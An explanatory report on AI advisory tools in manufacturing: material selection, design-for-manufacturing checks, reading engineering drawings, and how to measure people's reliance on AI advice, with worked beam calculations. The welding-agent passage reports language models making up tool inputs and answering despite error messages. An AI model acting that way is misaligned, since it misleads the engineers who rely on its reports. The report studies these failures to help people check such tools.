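# AI advice in manufacturing design and process decisions: where it helps and where engineers need to check it

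## What advisory tools do and how their advice reaches a finished part

Before a factory can make a metal part, engineers must decide what material to use, how exact each dimension must be, what order to make the cuts in and how fast to run the machine. Software has helped with these decisions for decades. Much of the newest software includes a language model, an AI model that produces text. *Foundation language models through the lens of manufacturing* (Aghaei and Ansari, 2026) reviews 84 studies of such models in factory operations, from production planning to warehousing.

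An advisory, or read-only, tool is software that makes recommendations but cannot change a drawing, a program or a machine setting. A person decides whether to act on the advice, so the result depends on how often the tool is right and how well people can tell when it is wrong.

### From an idea to an inspected part

Suppose a machine builder needs an L-shaped bracket to hold a 5 kg motor. The arm under the motor sticks out 80 mm from the frame and is 40 mm wide and 6 mm thick.

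The engineer first chooses a material. An advisory tool can rank alloys by stiffness, weight, cost and corrosion resistance, and it might recommend 6061-T6, a common aluminium alloy. T6 is the temper, or heat treatment, and it matters because the same alloy in its soft, annealed temper starts to bend permanently at about a fifth of the stress.

The next step is the drawing, which usually accompanies a 3D computer model (a CAD model). Each dimension has a tolerance, the permitted deviation from its stated value. For example, a 22 mm hole with a tolerance of ±0.02 mm may measure anything from 21.98 to 22.02 mm. Tight tolerances cost more because they require slower cuts and more measuring. Design for manufacturing (DFM) means shaping a part so that a shop can make it reliably and at reasonable cost. A DFM tool might flag a perfectly sharp inside corner, which a round spinning cutter cannot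 produce, and recommend a radius. *AgentsCAD* (2026) describes a DFM tool for 3D-printed parts. The tool combines language models with software that recognises geometric features. *Context-Aware Mapping of 2D Drawing Annotations to 3D CAD Features* (2026) covers a more modest task at the same step, matching the notes on a flat drawing to the features of the 3D model.

The process plan lists, in order, the operations, tools and settings the shop uses to make the part. For the bracket, the plan might be to saw a block, clamp it, mill the outside, drill the holes, turn the block over and mill the rest. An advisory tool can propose the order of operations, the cutters and the clamping.

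In CNC machining, a machine tool cuts the part by following a computer program, which CAM software generates from the part's geometry and the process plan. The programmer also needs cutting data (the speed, feed and depth of cut for each operation), and commercial machining assistants now recommend these too.

A machinist then cuts one bracket and an inspector measures it against the drawing. If it is slightly off, a tool can recommend a correction. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built to do this for titanium rotor blades. The tool combined 3D scans of 16 finished blades with simulations of the cutting, and split the error into parts that the engineers could link to the cutter's path, tool wear and the bending of the blade. In simulation, its proposed corrections reduced the error from around a hundredth of an inch to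 about a thousandth over most of the blade. A machinist would still have to cut a blade to confirm this.

### Four ways of producing advice

Tools that give similar-looking recommendations can arrive at them very differently, and this decides how much an engineer can check.

A fixed rule checker compares the part with a written list of limits. If the limit on hole depth is ten diameters, a 4 mm hole 60 mm deep breaks it, and the software can display the limit beside the measured depth so the engineer can dispute the rule. If nobody wrote a rule for a problem, the checker reports nothing, which looks the same on the screen as a pass.

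A physics or simulation model calculates what will happen. For the bracket's arm, a textbook formula gives the sag at the tip:

sag = F × L³ ÷ (3 × E × I)

Here F is the load (about 50 newtons), L is the length of the arm, E is the stiffness of the material, and I is a measure of the cross-section, width × thickness³ ÷ 12, or 720 mm⁴. With aluminium's stiffness of roughly 70,000 N/mm², the arm sags 0.17 mm. If someone has left steel's 200,000 in the input field, the answer is 0.06 mm, which looks just as plausible. But an engineer can inspect every number used in the calculation, including the incorrect stiffness.

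An optimiser that learns from trials does not need such a formula. The shop mills a few test pieces at different speeds and feeds and records how smooth each one is. The software fits a statistical model to the results and recommends the next setting to try, and the cycle repeats. The recommendation is based on the trial results and a prediction, often with a margin of uncertainty. The software cannot give a physical reason why one feed works better than another, and there is little data to support a prediction far outside the range of the trials.

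Language models are the most flexible of the four and the worst at showing the basis for their advice. They generate text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. Vision-language models also take images as input. When an engineer asks for reasons, the model generates them in the same way, so they may be good reasons but are not a record of how it produced the answer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that such models are often opaque and hard to audit. The agencies add that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

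One remedy is to have the language model handle the conversation and leave the calculations to the other kinds of software. In the rotor-blade tool of Hoang and colleagues, one language-model component interprets the engineer's question and passes it on. A second may calculate only by running fixed analysis programs, and a third looks up facts in a database drawn from the machining literature. A fourth checks the draft recommendation for physical plausibility, safety limits and a traceable source for each claim, then sends it back, refers it to a person or releases it for human approval. On tasks that required running the analysis programs correctly, this arrangement raised the success rate by up to 87.5 percentage points over a single model with access to the same programs. Such arrangements are not yet typical. Sadeqi Bajestani, Mun and Kim (2026), in *Human-in-the-loop and large language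 models in smart manufacturing*, found that many systems in the field still have little ability to estimate uncertainty or verify their output.

A language model can also give a wrong answer when the programs it uses work correctly. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with access to monitoring software for ultrasonic welding, a process that joins metal by vibration. The questions were simple, such as which of eight welds showed the most worn tool. The answer key was computed with the same software, so any mistake had to come from how the model used it. Three Anthropic models answered correctly in all 18 attempts, while OpenAI's gpt-4.1 did so in 7. In a separate audit of 72 attempts, the researchers traced the causes of all 15 failures. The models had skipped welds, named the first weld on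 the list after loading all eight at once, or made up inputs for a program that takes none and answered despite the error messages.

Two gpt-4.1 models from 2025 produced 17 of the 18 wrong answers in the main test, so such errors may be becoming less common on questions this easy. The method of checking still applies to stronger models. The researchers could see what had gone wrong from the log of every call and returned value, whereas the answer alone was only a weld number. But a clean log doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a language model can accurately report the output of a monitoring program that is itself wrong about the weld. One such program, which classifies the condition of the metal surface, was right only 57% of the time when the researchers tested it on tool conditions missing from its training data.

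### What read-only access prevents, and what it lets through

A read-only tool cannot start a spindle, overwrite a program or alter a machine's settings, so someone always has a chance to consider its advice before a machine acts on it. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that acts directly on controls, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. For AI that only recommends, they suggest putting its advice through the plant's existing change management process, in which people review and approve any change. Their guidance is voluntary and written for critical infrastructure, but the same reasoning applies to a machine shop.

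A wrong value from an advisory tool can reach the finished part when a person copies it down. Suppose the tool recommends a tolerance of ±0.2 mm for a motor's 22 mm hole, where the motor needs ±0.02 mm, and the engineer types it into the drawing. The programmer works to that drawing, and the inspector measures against it. A 22.15 mm hole therefore passes inspection, but the motor sits loose in it. CISA lists false information reaching decision makers as a separate risk that could damage equipment or halt production.

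Several later checks may still catch a bad recommendation, but each one compares the part with something specific.

| Check | What people compare | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing review | The drawing with a second engineer's knowledge | Missing dimensions, odd tolerances | A plausible wrong value that the reviewer takes on trust |
| Toolpath simulation | The cutter's planned movement with the 3D model and clamps | Collisions, metal left uncut | A wrong dimension in the model, the wrong alloy in the clamp |
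| Measuring the first part | The part with the drawing | Wrong size, misplaced holes | Wrong alloy or temper, a wrong value on the drawing, any feature nobody measures |
| X-ray fluorescence (a handheld test of chemical composition) | The metal with the specified alloy | Mixed-up alloys | Wrong temper, a poor choice of alloy in the specification |
| Load test | The part's behaviour with the required strength | A part that is too weak | Slow damage from fatigue, heat or corrosion |

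The bracket shows how an error can get past these checks. If the drawing specifies annealed 6061 instead of T6, every dimension can be correct and the part will still pass the X-ray test, which identifies the alloy but not its temper. The machinist may notice that the metal cuts badly, since annealed aluminium is gummy. Under the motor's weight, the stress at the root of the arm is about 17 N/mm², which either temper can carry. A jolt that multiplies the load by four raises the stress to about 67 N/mm². Annealed 6061 yields at about 55 N/mm², so the arm would stay bent, while T6 doesn't yield until about 276 N/mm².

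A 2005 refinery fire in Texas, which did not involve AI, is a well-known case of a part with the right dimensions but the wrong alloy. CSB's *BP Texas City, TX Refinery Fire* (2006) reports that a maintenance contractor took apart some hydrogen piping and swapped two elbows when reassembling it. One was carbon steel and the other alloy steel, but they looked the same and had identical dimensions. Hot hydrogen weakens carbon steel, and the misplaced carbon steel elbow burst after about three months, causing a reported $30 million in damage. The refinery had equipment that could quickly tell the two steels apart. Its procedure required the test when alloy parts entered the warehouse and when they left it for new construction, but not during maintenance.

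A well-placed test can catch a problem that no one suspects. U.S. Steel described an example in a December 1997 letter, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission holds as a *Part 21 Report*. A maker of pipe fittings found mixed steel in its stock after a routine mechanical test gave a suspicious result and chemical analysis confirmed that the material was out of specification.

Both cases bear on what should count as human review of AI advice. The term is useful if it means that a competent person checks the advice against evidence other than the tool's own output before anyone acts on it. Rereading the recommendation or asking the tool whether it is sure does not count.

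### Measuring whether people follow the advice

Deference means choosing what the tool recommends, whether it is right or wrong. Over-reliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. As rates:

- deference = recommendations followed ÷ all recommendations
- over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations
- under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

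For example, an engineer might receive ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and follow six of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Deference is then 8 out of 10 (80%), over-reliance is 2 out of 3 (67%), and under-reliance is 1 out of 7 (14%). If rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right choice, the engineer makes seven good decisions. A colleague who accepts all ten without reading them also makes seven, with 100% over-reliance and zero under-reliance. The rates are useful because they distinguish two people who made the same number of good decisions.

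The rates also help show whether an improvement is real. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model that was right exactly 75% of the time. Among people who saw only the model's verdict, under-reliance was 32% and over-reliance 56%. Another group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a written explanation. Their under-reliance was 23% and their over-reliance 65%, though the experiment was too small to confirm the difference in over-reliance. This group made the correct decision 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the first group, mostly because they agreed more often with a tool that was usually right rather than because their judgement improved. They would have scored 75% by following it every time. The participants were ordinary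 car buyers, so the percentages are poor estimates for engineers.

Much manufacturing advice is a number, and yes-or-no rates fit such advice poorly. Researchers instead use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift their answer toward the AI's. An engineer who planned a 4 mm wall, saw a recommendation of 6 mm and settled on 5 mm gave the advice a weight of one half.

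Published rates also use different denominators. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) give a formula that divides by all initial disagreements, whether the AI was right or wrong. Suppose the engineer with ten recommendations initially disagreed with five, two of which were wrong. Of the two wrong options they accepted, they had favoured one before seeing the advice and switched to the other from a correct choice. For the same ten decisions, over-reliance is then 67% (two of three) by the definition above, 50% (one of two) by the *Adjust for Trust* method and 20% (one of five) by Raees and Papangelis's formula.

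## Choosing materials: language models compared with engineers

Material choice is hard to test because it rarely has one right answer. Manufacturers sell bicycle frames in steel, aluminium, titanium and carbon fibre, and each suits some riders. Researchers at the design software company Autodesk and at Carnegie Mellon University therefore asked engineers to rate materials rather than choose the best one, then put the same questions to language models. *Material Selection Using Large Language Models* (Jain, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) reports results for GPT-4 alone. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection* (Grandi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, compares three models and several ways of asking the questions.

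### The engineers' ratings

The survey covered four products: a kitchen utensil grip, a sports safety helmet, a spacecraft component and an underwater component. It combined each product with each of four requirements (lightweight, high strength, heat resistant and corrosion resistant), which made 16 scenarios. In each scenario, respondents rated nine materials from 0 (unsatisfactory) to 10 (excellent). The materials were steel, aluminium, titanium, glass, wood, composites (such as carbon fibre in resin), elastomers (rubbers), thermoplastics (plastics that soften when heated) and thermosets (plastics that do not).

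Autodesk recruited people who had worked as materials scientists, materials engineers, design engineers or in related jobs. Participants in the first study averaged 16 years of experience. The larger study kept the 136 respondents who had chosen materials professionally and collected 10,544 ratings from them, or about 73 for each pairing of material and scenario. Many people stopped partway, and 67 of the 138 respondents in the published dataset answered everything (Jain, Grandi and colleagues, 2024, *MSEval*).

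The experts' ratings varied widely. Every material received at least one 0 and one 10, and the standard deviations ranged from 2.85 points for aluminium to 3.23 for steel. Some of this variation makes sense, since a material that suits a spacecraft may be wrong for a kitchen utensil. But Grandi and colleagues suspect that the experts also disagreed with each other because the questions left out so much. For the underwater component, respondents had to guess its depth, function and cost limit.

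### How far the models were from the engineers

The three models were GPT-4 (January 2024 version); Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI; and MechGPT, a smaller model with extra training on the mechanics of materials. All three are now old. The researchers measured the gap between the models and the experts in two ways.

The z-score shows whether a model rates materials too high or too low:

z = (model's score − experts' average) ÷ experts' standard deviation

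If the experts average 5 with a standard deviation of 3 and the model answers 8, its z-score is +1. Errors in opposite directions cancel when z-scores are averaged, so a model can be badly wrong on every question and still average zero.

The mean absolute error avoids this. It is the average distance between the model's score and each expert's score, whether the model scored higher or lower. Its weakness is that it cannot reach zero when the experts disagree. If half of them rate a material 2 and the other half 8, the lowest possible error is 3, which any score from 2 to 8 gives.

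The table gives the mean absolute error, in points on the ten-point scale, for each way of asking.

| How the researchers asked | GPT-4 | Mixtral | MechGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One material at a time | 2.95 | 3.24 | 3.02 |
| One at a time, after two worked examples | 3.12 | 3.23 | 3.27 |
| All nine materials in one question | 2.91 | 2.86 | 3.37 |
| One at a time, after the model wrote out its reasoning | 3.48 | 3.31 | 3.33 |

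An error of 3 is hard to judge because even the best possible answers would have some error. A crude comparison is a tool that ignores the question and always answers with the experts' overall average. Its error would be at most about 3.35, because that was the standard deviation of all the expert ratings together, and an average absolute deviation can't exceed the standard deviation. The best result in the table is 2.86, and GPT-4 did worse than the tool that ignores the question when it reasoned first.

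The first study's results seem more encouraging. GPT-4's average score was within one standard deviation of the experts' average for eight of the nine materials, all except titanium, and Jain and colleagues concluded that such models could be valuable aids in choosing materials. But the standard deviations were near 3, so that range covers about six points of a ten-point scale. Averaging over all 16 scenarios also hides whether the model gave a high score to the right material for each scenario, which is what an engineer needs.

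### Flat scores, high scores and titanium

Grandi and colleagues identified two failure modes. In one, the scores barely changed with the scenario. Mixtral gave titanium a 9 almost regardless of the product or requirement, and GPT-4 usually gave thermosets a 7. Such a tool may correctly rank titanium above wood for a spacecraft, but it would rank them the same way for a spatula, because its scores reflect each material's general reputation.

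The models' other failure was overrating materials. When the researchers asked about one material at a time, the average z-score was 0.45, or somewhat more than one point on the scale. (The absolute error was 3 points, which doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low, although the paper at one point says the models scored materials 3 points above the experts.) Scores for steel and the plastics were the most inflated. If nearly every material gets a 7 or an 8, the scores give an engineer little reason to rule any out.

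*Safer by Design* (Grandi, 2025), Autodesk's own summary, reports that the models strongly preferred "exotic" materials such as titanium and composites, even where these were impractical for cost-sensitive or mass-produced designs. The models did rate those two highest, but so did the experts, who gave both a median score of 8, compared with 6 for aluminium and 4 for steel. None of the questions mentioned cost, and Jain and colleagues give that as the reason both people and the model favoured expensive materials. The survey therefore can't show that a model ignores a budget it is given, only that leaving the budget out can lead it to favour titanium. An engineer can fix that by including the budget in the question.

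Of the prompting methods, the researchers recommend "parallel prompting", which means asking for all nine scores in a single question. It reduced the average error only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.05. Mixtral's accuracy improved considerably, GPT-4's barely changed, and MechGPT's got worse because it began giving many materials a 0. The average z-score fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but this overstates the improvement because part of the drop came from MechGPT's overly low scores offsetting the other models' high ones.

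Asking about steel, wood and titanium together may have helped because the model could compare them, whereas a model asked only about titanium can rely on the metal's reputation. The study did not test this explanation. The time saving is clearer, as 16 questions replaced 144 and GPT-4 finished in 35 seconds instead of 3 minutes. GPT-4 took 57 minutes when it wrote out its reasoning first.

### Were the engineers right?

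The study treats the experts' ratings as correct, an assumption stated in its limitations section. GPT-4's largest errors are a good place to test that assumption.

For a lightweight kitchen grip, GPT-4 rated elastomers 6.2 points above the experts, whose average was therefore at most 3.8 out of 10. Soft rubber grips are common on kitchen tools, so GPT-4's high rating seems reasonable. For a lightweight sports helmet, it rated steel 4.6 points below the experts, whose average was therefore at least 4.6. Steel is heavy for a sports helmet, so the lower rating seems reasonable too. Other large differences look like real mistakes, such as rating wood more than 5 points above the experts for a lightweight underwater component. The error figure counts all these differences the same way.

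So how closely a model matches the survey is only weak evidence of whether its choices are right. A model could match the experts perfectly and share their mistakes, and nobody made and tested parts to find out who was right. The categories are also too broad for a real decision. "Aluminium" includes both the soft and the hardened 6061 of the bracket example, and "thermoplastic" covers plastics that soften at very different temperatures, a difference that mattered for a printed aircraft part made of an unsuitable plastic.

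### A check by hand

For some requirements, an engineer can rank materials with a short formula instead of a survey. The Cambridge engineer Michael Ashby popularised these formulas, called performance indices, each of which applies to one job. The index for a light, stiff beam follows from the sag formula used for the bracket's arm.

Suppose the arm has a square cross-section whose size the engineer may choose. Its area is A, and the measure of cross-section I becomes A² ÷ 12. Putting that into the sag formula gives:

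sag = 4 × F × L³ ÷ (E × A²)

The load F, the length L and the permitted sag are fixed. A stiffer material (higher E) can therefore have a smaller area, in proportion to 1 ÷ √E. The mass is density × area × length, so it is proportional to density ÷ √E. The lightest beam comes from the material with the highest value of:

√E ÷ density

The table applies typical values to the bracket's 80 mm arm, with a load of 50 newtons and a permitted sag of 0.17 mm.

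| Material | Stiffness E (GPa) | Density (g/cm³) | √E ÷ density | Mass of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 200 | 7.85 | 1.8 | 34 g |
| Titanium alloy | 114 | 4.43 | 2.4 | 26 g |
| Aluminium alloy | 70 | 2.70 | 3.1 | 20 g |

For the same stiffness, the titanium arm is slimmer than the aluminium one but weighs almost 30% more, so aluminium is the better choice even before considering price. This simple calculation gives an engineer a specific reason to question a tool that recommends titanium for a light, stiff bracket.

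The index accounts only for stiffness and density. Glass, at about 70 GPa and 2.5 g/cm³, scores 3.3 and beats aluminium, but a glass bracket would shatter. Spruce along the grain scores about 7 and beats every metal in the table, though the surveyed experts gave wood a median of 2. Its high score is one reason early aircraft had wooden spars. If the part has to be strong instead of stiff, the index changes to the yield strength to the power of two-thirds, divided by density. A common titanium alloy then beats 6061-T6 aluminium, by about 21 to 16. If there is no room for a thicker section, a light material loses most of its advantage, because the aluminium arm has to be thicker than the titanium one to be as stiff.

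Before checking a recommendation this way, the engineer has to know whether stiffness, strength or space limits the design. The survey's term "lightweight" doesn't specify which one.

### What newer tests change

Newer models score much higher on tests of materials knowledge. The usual test is MaScQA, a set of 650 questions from an Indian graduate entrance exam in engineering. *Exploring the Expertise of Large Language Models in Materials Science* (Bajan and Lambard, 2025) tested 15 models on 644 of the questions. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, got about 84% right. A multiple-choice answer counted as correct if the letter was right, even when the reasoning beside it was wrong. By October 2026, a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had scored 94.8%, so the test is no longer much use for telling good models apart.

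The same small model scored only 36.7% on a harder test, *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has 330 multiple-choice problems based on recent research, some of it unpublished. Each problem describes a real study, and the model must work out a result that the researchers have withheld or draw a conclusion from part of the evidence. The models had no search or other tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the general-purpose models, with 53.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3%.

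The mistakes resemble the overrating seen in 2024. Most of the problems have several correct options, and a response that includes any wrong one scores zero. On these problems, 83% of the general-purpose models' wrong answers included an outcome that the study had not reported, and about half contained every correct option plus at least one extra. The models tended to accept any option that sounded plausible. GPT-6 Astra did this least and more often erred by leaving out a correct option, so the tendency seems to weaken in stronger models. The test can't show whether models still give the flat scores seen in 2024, because its questions are about research results, many of them involving composites, rather than which material suits a helmet.

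All five general-purpose models in the analysis failed to solve the same 129 problems, and on 81 of those at least three models gave the same wrong answer. An engineer who checks one model's advice against another company's model may therefore get the same mistake twice, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that the material is right.

*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 systems that design whole objects, such as a wheelchair. It checked each design's shape and moving parts, and whether the design gave enough information about its materials for someone to make the object. The Autodesk survey covered only how well a material would suit a product, and did not include a design that used the material.

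### Connecting a model to materials data

An early attempt to correct models' reliance on a material's reputation by letting them look up information went badly. *Evaluating the Role of Model Size in Agentic AI* (Ying, Grandi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Autodesk survey with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024. It used the same four ways of asking as before and added a fifth, in which the model could search Wikipedia before scoring. The version with search had the largest absolute error of the five. Its average z-score was among the best, but mostly because its scores were too high about as often as they were too low. Larger models' scores were not reliably closer to the experts', and the 14-billion-parameter model failed so often that the researchers dropped it from most of the analysis.

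Wikipedia is a poor source of information about materials, and many of the summaries the search returned were repeated or irrelevant. The result is little evidence of how a model would perform with access to a proper property database, which Ying and colleagues suggest trying next.

Several recent designs use language models to help choose materials. *US 12,393,573 B1* (USPTO, 2025), a patent, describes a method in which several language models each turn a description of the assembly into filters, such as a minimum strength. Software combines the filters and searches a materials database, and a later step evaluates simulation results. MaterialMind, a hackathon prototype in *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), retrieves passages from technical literature and ranks candidates by performance, stability, cost and availability, with a page citation for each claim. A University of Washington project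 (2026) aimed to have an AI agent extract data from research papers and rank the materials by Ashby's indices. These sources describe how the tools work but do not establish that the tools choose better materials.

Connecting a language model to a materials database clearly makes its answers easier to check. *What do Large Language Models know about materials?* (Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti, 2025) gives the example of a small open model that completes a sentence about the stiffness of steel with 200 GPa. That figure is good for almost any steel, so the model's memory is enough for a beam calculation that depends on stiffness. But strength varies several-fold between steels, and a remembered value for "steel" could belong to any of them. A database entry names the grade and its condition, and the engineer can compare both with the supplier's certificate.

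Checking a choice against a numerical limit can also show that it is wrong even though it sounds right. *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (2025) describes a system that used GPT-4o to find a starting point for a light, strong alloy. GPT-4o recommended titanium and picked Ti-185 from a handbook, in minutes and for less than a dollar. Ti-185 has a reputation as a light, strong titanium alloy, but its estimated density was 4.70 g/cm³ and the design required less than 4.36. The system then refined the composition.

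Filtering a materials database works only for limits that somebody has written down. If the language model turns "bracket near the engine" into filters for strength and weight but omits temperature, the database will return accurate data on materials that soften in service. The engineer should therefore check the filters against the part's actual loads, temperatures, surroundings and budget before reading the ranking.

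## Checking drawings for parts that are hard to make

A round cutter cannot produce a sharp inside corner, so the designer has to give each pocket a corner radius at least as large as the cutter's. A pocket with 3 mm corner radii needs a cutter no more than 6 mm in diameter.

Depth matters too. A pocket 30 mm deep needs a cutter that sticks out at least 30 mm, and the cutter bends under the cutting force much as the bracket's arm sags under the motor. For a round rod of diameter d, the term I in the sag formula is π × d⁴ ÷ 64, which gives:

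bending at the tip = 64 × F × L³ ÷ (3 × π × E × d⁴)

A sideways force of 50 newtons bends a 6 mm solid carbide cutter (E of about 600,000 N/mm²) by 0.012 mm. If the designer halves the corner radius to 1.5 mm, the shop needs a 3 mm cutter, which bends 16 times as far, or 0.19 mm. The machinist can take lighter cuts to reduce the force, but then the pocket takes longer and costs more. A DFM rule reduces this to a simple limit, for example that a pocket may be no deeper than four cutter diameters.

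Applying the limit is easy once the tool has the pocket's corner radius and depth. On a drawing, the radius may be beside the pocket in the top view or in a note covering all unlabeled radii. The depth is in a side view, where the pocket may be only a few dashed lines, and the tool has to work out that both views show the same pocket. It also has to know how the shop will make the part, because sharp inside corners are not a problem in 3D printing.

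Commercial DFM software avoids much of this by checking the 3D model, which contains the exact geometry. But many companies still put tolerances, materials and finishing instructions only on drawings, so researchers have been testing whether vision-language models can read them.

### TechMB: small models on simple drawings

Kunz, Klostermeier and colleagues (2025), in *TechMB*, tested AI models small enough to run on a designer's own computer. Mechanical engineering students produced 180 drawings from 3D models submitted by Autodesk Fusion 360 users. Nobody knew what the parts were for, so the students chose materials and tolerances freely. The test therefore can't show whether an AI model would detect a tolerance that is wrong for the part's function.

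The 947 questions follow the order in which an engineer might check a drawing.

| What the model had to find | Skill | Questions | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The material | Reading text | 180 | – |
| The default tolerance scheme | Reading text | 180 | – |
| The permitted deviation of an 18 mm length with no tolerance of its own | Visual understanding | 178 | 12.5% |
| The part's overall width, height and depth | Visual understanding | 155 | 25% |
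| Which features it has, such as holes and pockets | Visual understanding | 105 | – |
| The best main manufacturing process | Visual reasoning | 134 | 20% |
| Any problem in making it | Visual reasoning | 15 | – |

None of the 15 models did well across the whole set, and Kunz and colleagues judged the answers inadequate for practical use. The models showed some promise at extracting text but had more trouble reasoning about manufacturing. On the 18 mm and overall-size questions, several scored worse than random guessing.

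The question about overall size mostly tests visual perception, because the model has to find the outermost dimensions in each view. The 18 mm question can also require knowledge that is not on the drawing. For example, a drawing might say only "ISO 2768-m", which refers to an international standard whose table gives ±0.2 mm for lengths from 6 to 30 mm. A model that copies the note correctly may still fail to give the tolerance.

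The instructions may also have lowered the scores. Models were supposed to answer "???" unless absolutely certain, and that answer could only count as wrong. A cautious model could therefore score lower than one that guessed, even though an engineer would much rather see "???" than a wrong tolerance.

Several models did relatively well on the last type of question, the one DFM tools are meant to answer. The choices included a sharp internal corner, a hole too deep for its tool and a thin wall that might bend. But there were only 15 questions, so each answer changes the score by almost 7 percentage points. A model that tends to answer "no manufacturability issue" would also do well on any batch of mostly sound parts.

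### Larger models and the problem of relating views

Larger models do better, though they still make many mistakes on full drawing sheets. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on mechanical, architectural and transport drawings. An answer counted as correct only if all its essential content was right. On the 174 mechanical questions, GPT-5.6 Sol got 59% right, Gemini 3.5 Flash 57% and the older GPT-5.5 41%.

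The researchers also sorted a sample of the errors by where the model went wrong. The largest group, 47%, were failures to work out how parts of the drawing relate to each other. A model has to do this when, for example, a pocket's depth and corner radius appear in different views. In another 23% of the errors the model failed at the final engineering reasoning, and in 17% it attached information to the wrong object. Only 12% were misreadings of a local detail.

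In a follow-up with four models, three of them from the main test, supplying overlapping close-ups along with the full drawing raised average accuracy across the three fields from 36% to 49%. Having the model first pick out the likely region and then reread it lowered accuracy on mechanical drawings from 44% to 36%, possibly because a close-up of the pocket from above leaves out the side view that gives its depth.

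Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026) tested this difficulty separately in *Blueprint2CAD*. They showed six models a front-view line drawing and a shaded picture of a part, usually seen from another side, and asked whether both showed the same part. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 52% and 67%.

Models with similar scores made very different mistakes. Gemini 3.6 Flash recognised only 36% of the matching pairs but rejected 95% of the mismatched ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 73% and rejected 54%. Asking Claude to reason step by step first made it lean towards rejecting pairs instead. It then recognised 52% of the matching pairs and rejected 83% of the mismatched ones, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Claude's results also varied with the viewing angle, and it recognised 98% of the matching parts seen from the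 right and 46% of those seen from above. The test used clean, computer-generated drawings with no tolerances, section views or title blocks (the table of part information in the corner of a sheet), so real drawings would introduce other sources of error.

Specialised training can make up for a model's small size. In *MechVQA*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on questions about mechanical drawings, and it beat the strongest closed commercial model they tested by 7.57 percentage points. For some of the questions, experts had removed a necessary dimension or inserted a wrong one, which is close to what a drawing checker has to find. But the specialised model was trained on the same kinds of questions as the test, and for many of them the answer counted as correct was the one several strong models had agreed on. Kou and colleagues also left out old blueprints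 and company-specific drafting habits, which a machine shop may see every day.

The best current models are probably better than any of these percentages suggest. *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 with tools on a test of CAD work, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1. The test includes rebuilding parts from engineering drawings, but it also includes wiring circuit boards, so the score does not measure drawing-reading alone.

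### Checking a drawing against a rulebook

A DFM tool may also have to find the right rule in a long document. The first well-known test of this was DesignQA, which Doris and colleagues published in 2024. Its roughly 1,450 questions came from the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a student race-car competition, and from the MIT team's own design data. In one group of questions, the model had to determine whether the dimensions on a drawing complied with a particular rule. GPT-4o answered 83% of these correctly when given the whole rulebook, and 68% when given only the passages that search software picked as relevant. The older GPT-4 got 53% with the whole rulebook, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

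*MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) improved the search by retrieving pages of the rulebook as images, which preserves the tables and figures. The version that did best on dimensions also cuts the drawing into four overlapping pieces, enlarges them and has a model describe each in words before another step produces the answer. It scored 82% with GPT-5-mini, effectively a tie with GPT-4o's 83% because the researchers ran each version only once. But the system avoids sending the whole rulebook with every question, which can cost up to 25 times as much as sending excerpts.

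Adding more automation did not help here. When a language model chose the method separately for each question, accuracy on dimensions fell to 67%.

At 82% accuracy, nearly one verdict in five is wrong. The main difficulty was finding the component that the rule referred to. If a rule limits the gap between two tubes and the model measures the gap to a third tube instead, it can quote the right rule, do the subtraction correctly and still pass a car that breaks the rule. Engineers should therefore check which parts the model measured before they check the arithmetic. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues recommend using the system as an aid rather than an authority.

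### Letting fixed rules make the recommendation

A hybrid design limits the model to reading the drawing and leaves the recommendation to fixed rules. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Drawings to Decisions*, describe one that works in three steps:

1. Image-recognition software finds each callout (a dimension, symbol or note) and cuts it out of the drawing.
2. A small vision-language model turns the callout into labelled fields, such as "diameter 28 mm, tolerance ±0.05 mm".
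3. Fixed rules match the fields to machining operations and tools.

For six M5 threaded holes in medium-carbon steel, for example, the rules recommend drilling to 4.2 mm and then cutting the thread with an M5 tap. An engineer can check each field against the drawing and look up the rule that used it.

The rules are reliable only if the fields are extracted correctly. In a test of two models, 88.5% of the fields produced by the better one were correct. It did well on geometric tolerances (93%) and ordinary dimensions (86%), which are also the most common callouts. It did much worse on materials (67%), title blocks (52%) and general tolerances (50%), although the test probably contained few general tolerances. An error in the material or general tolerance can affect the whole part, rather than the single feature affected by a misread dimension.

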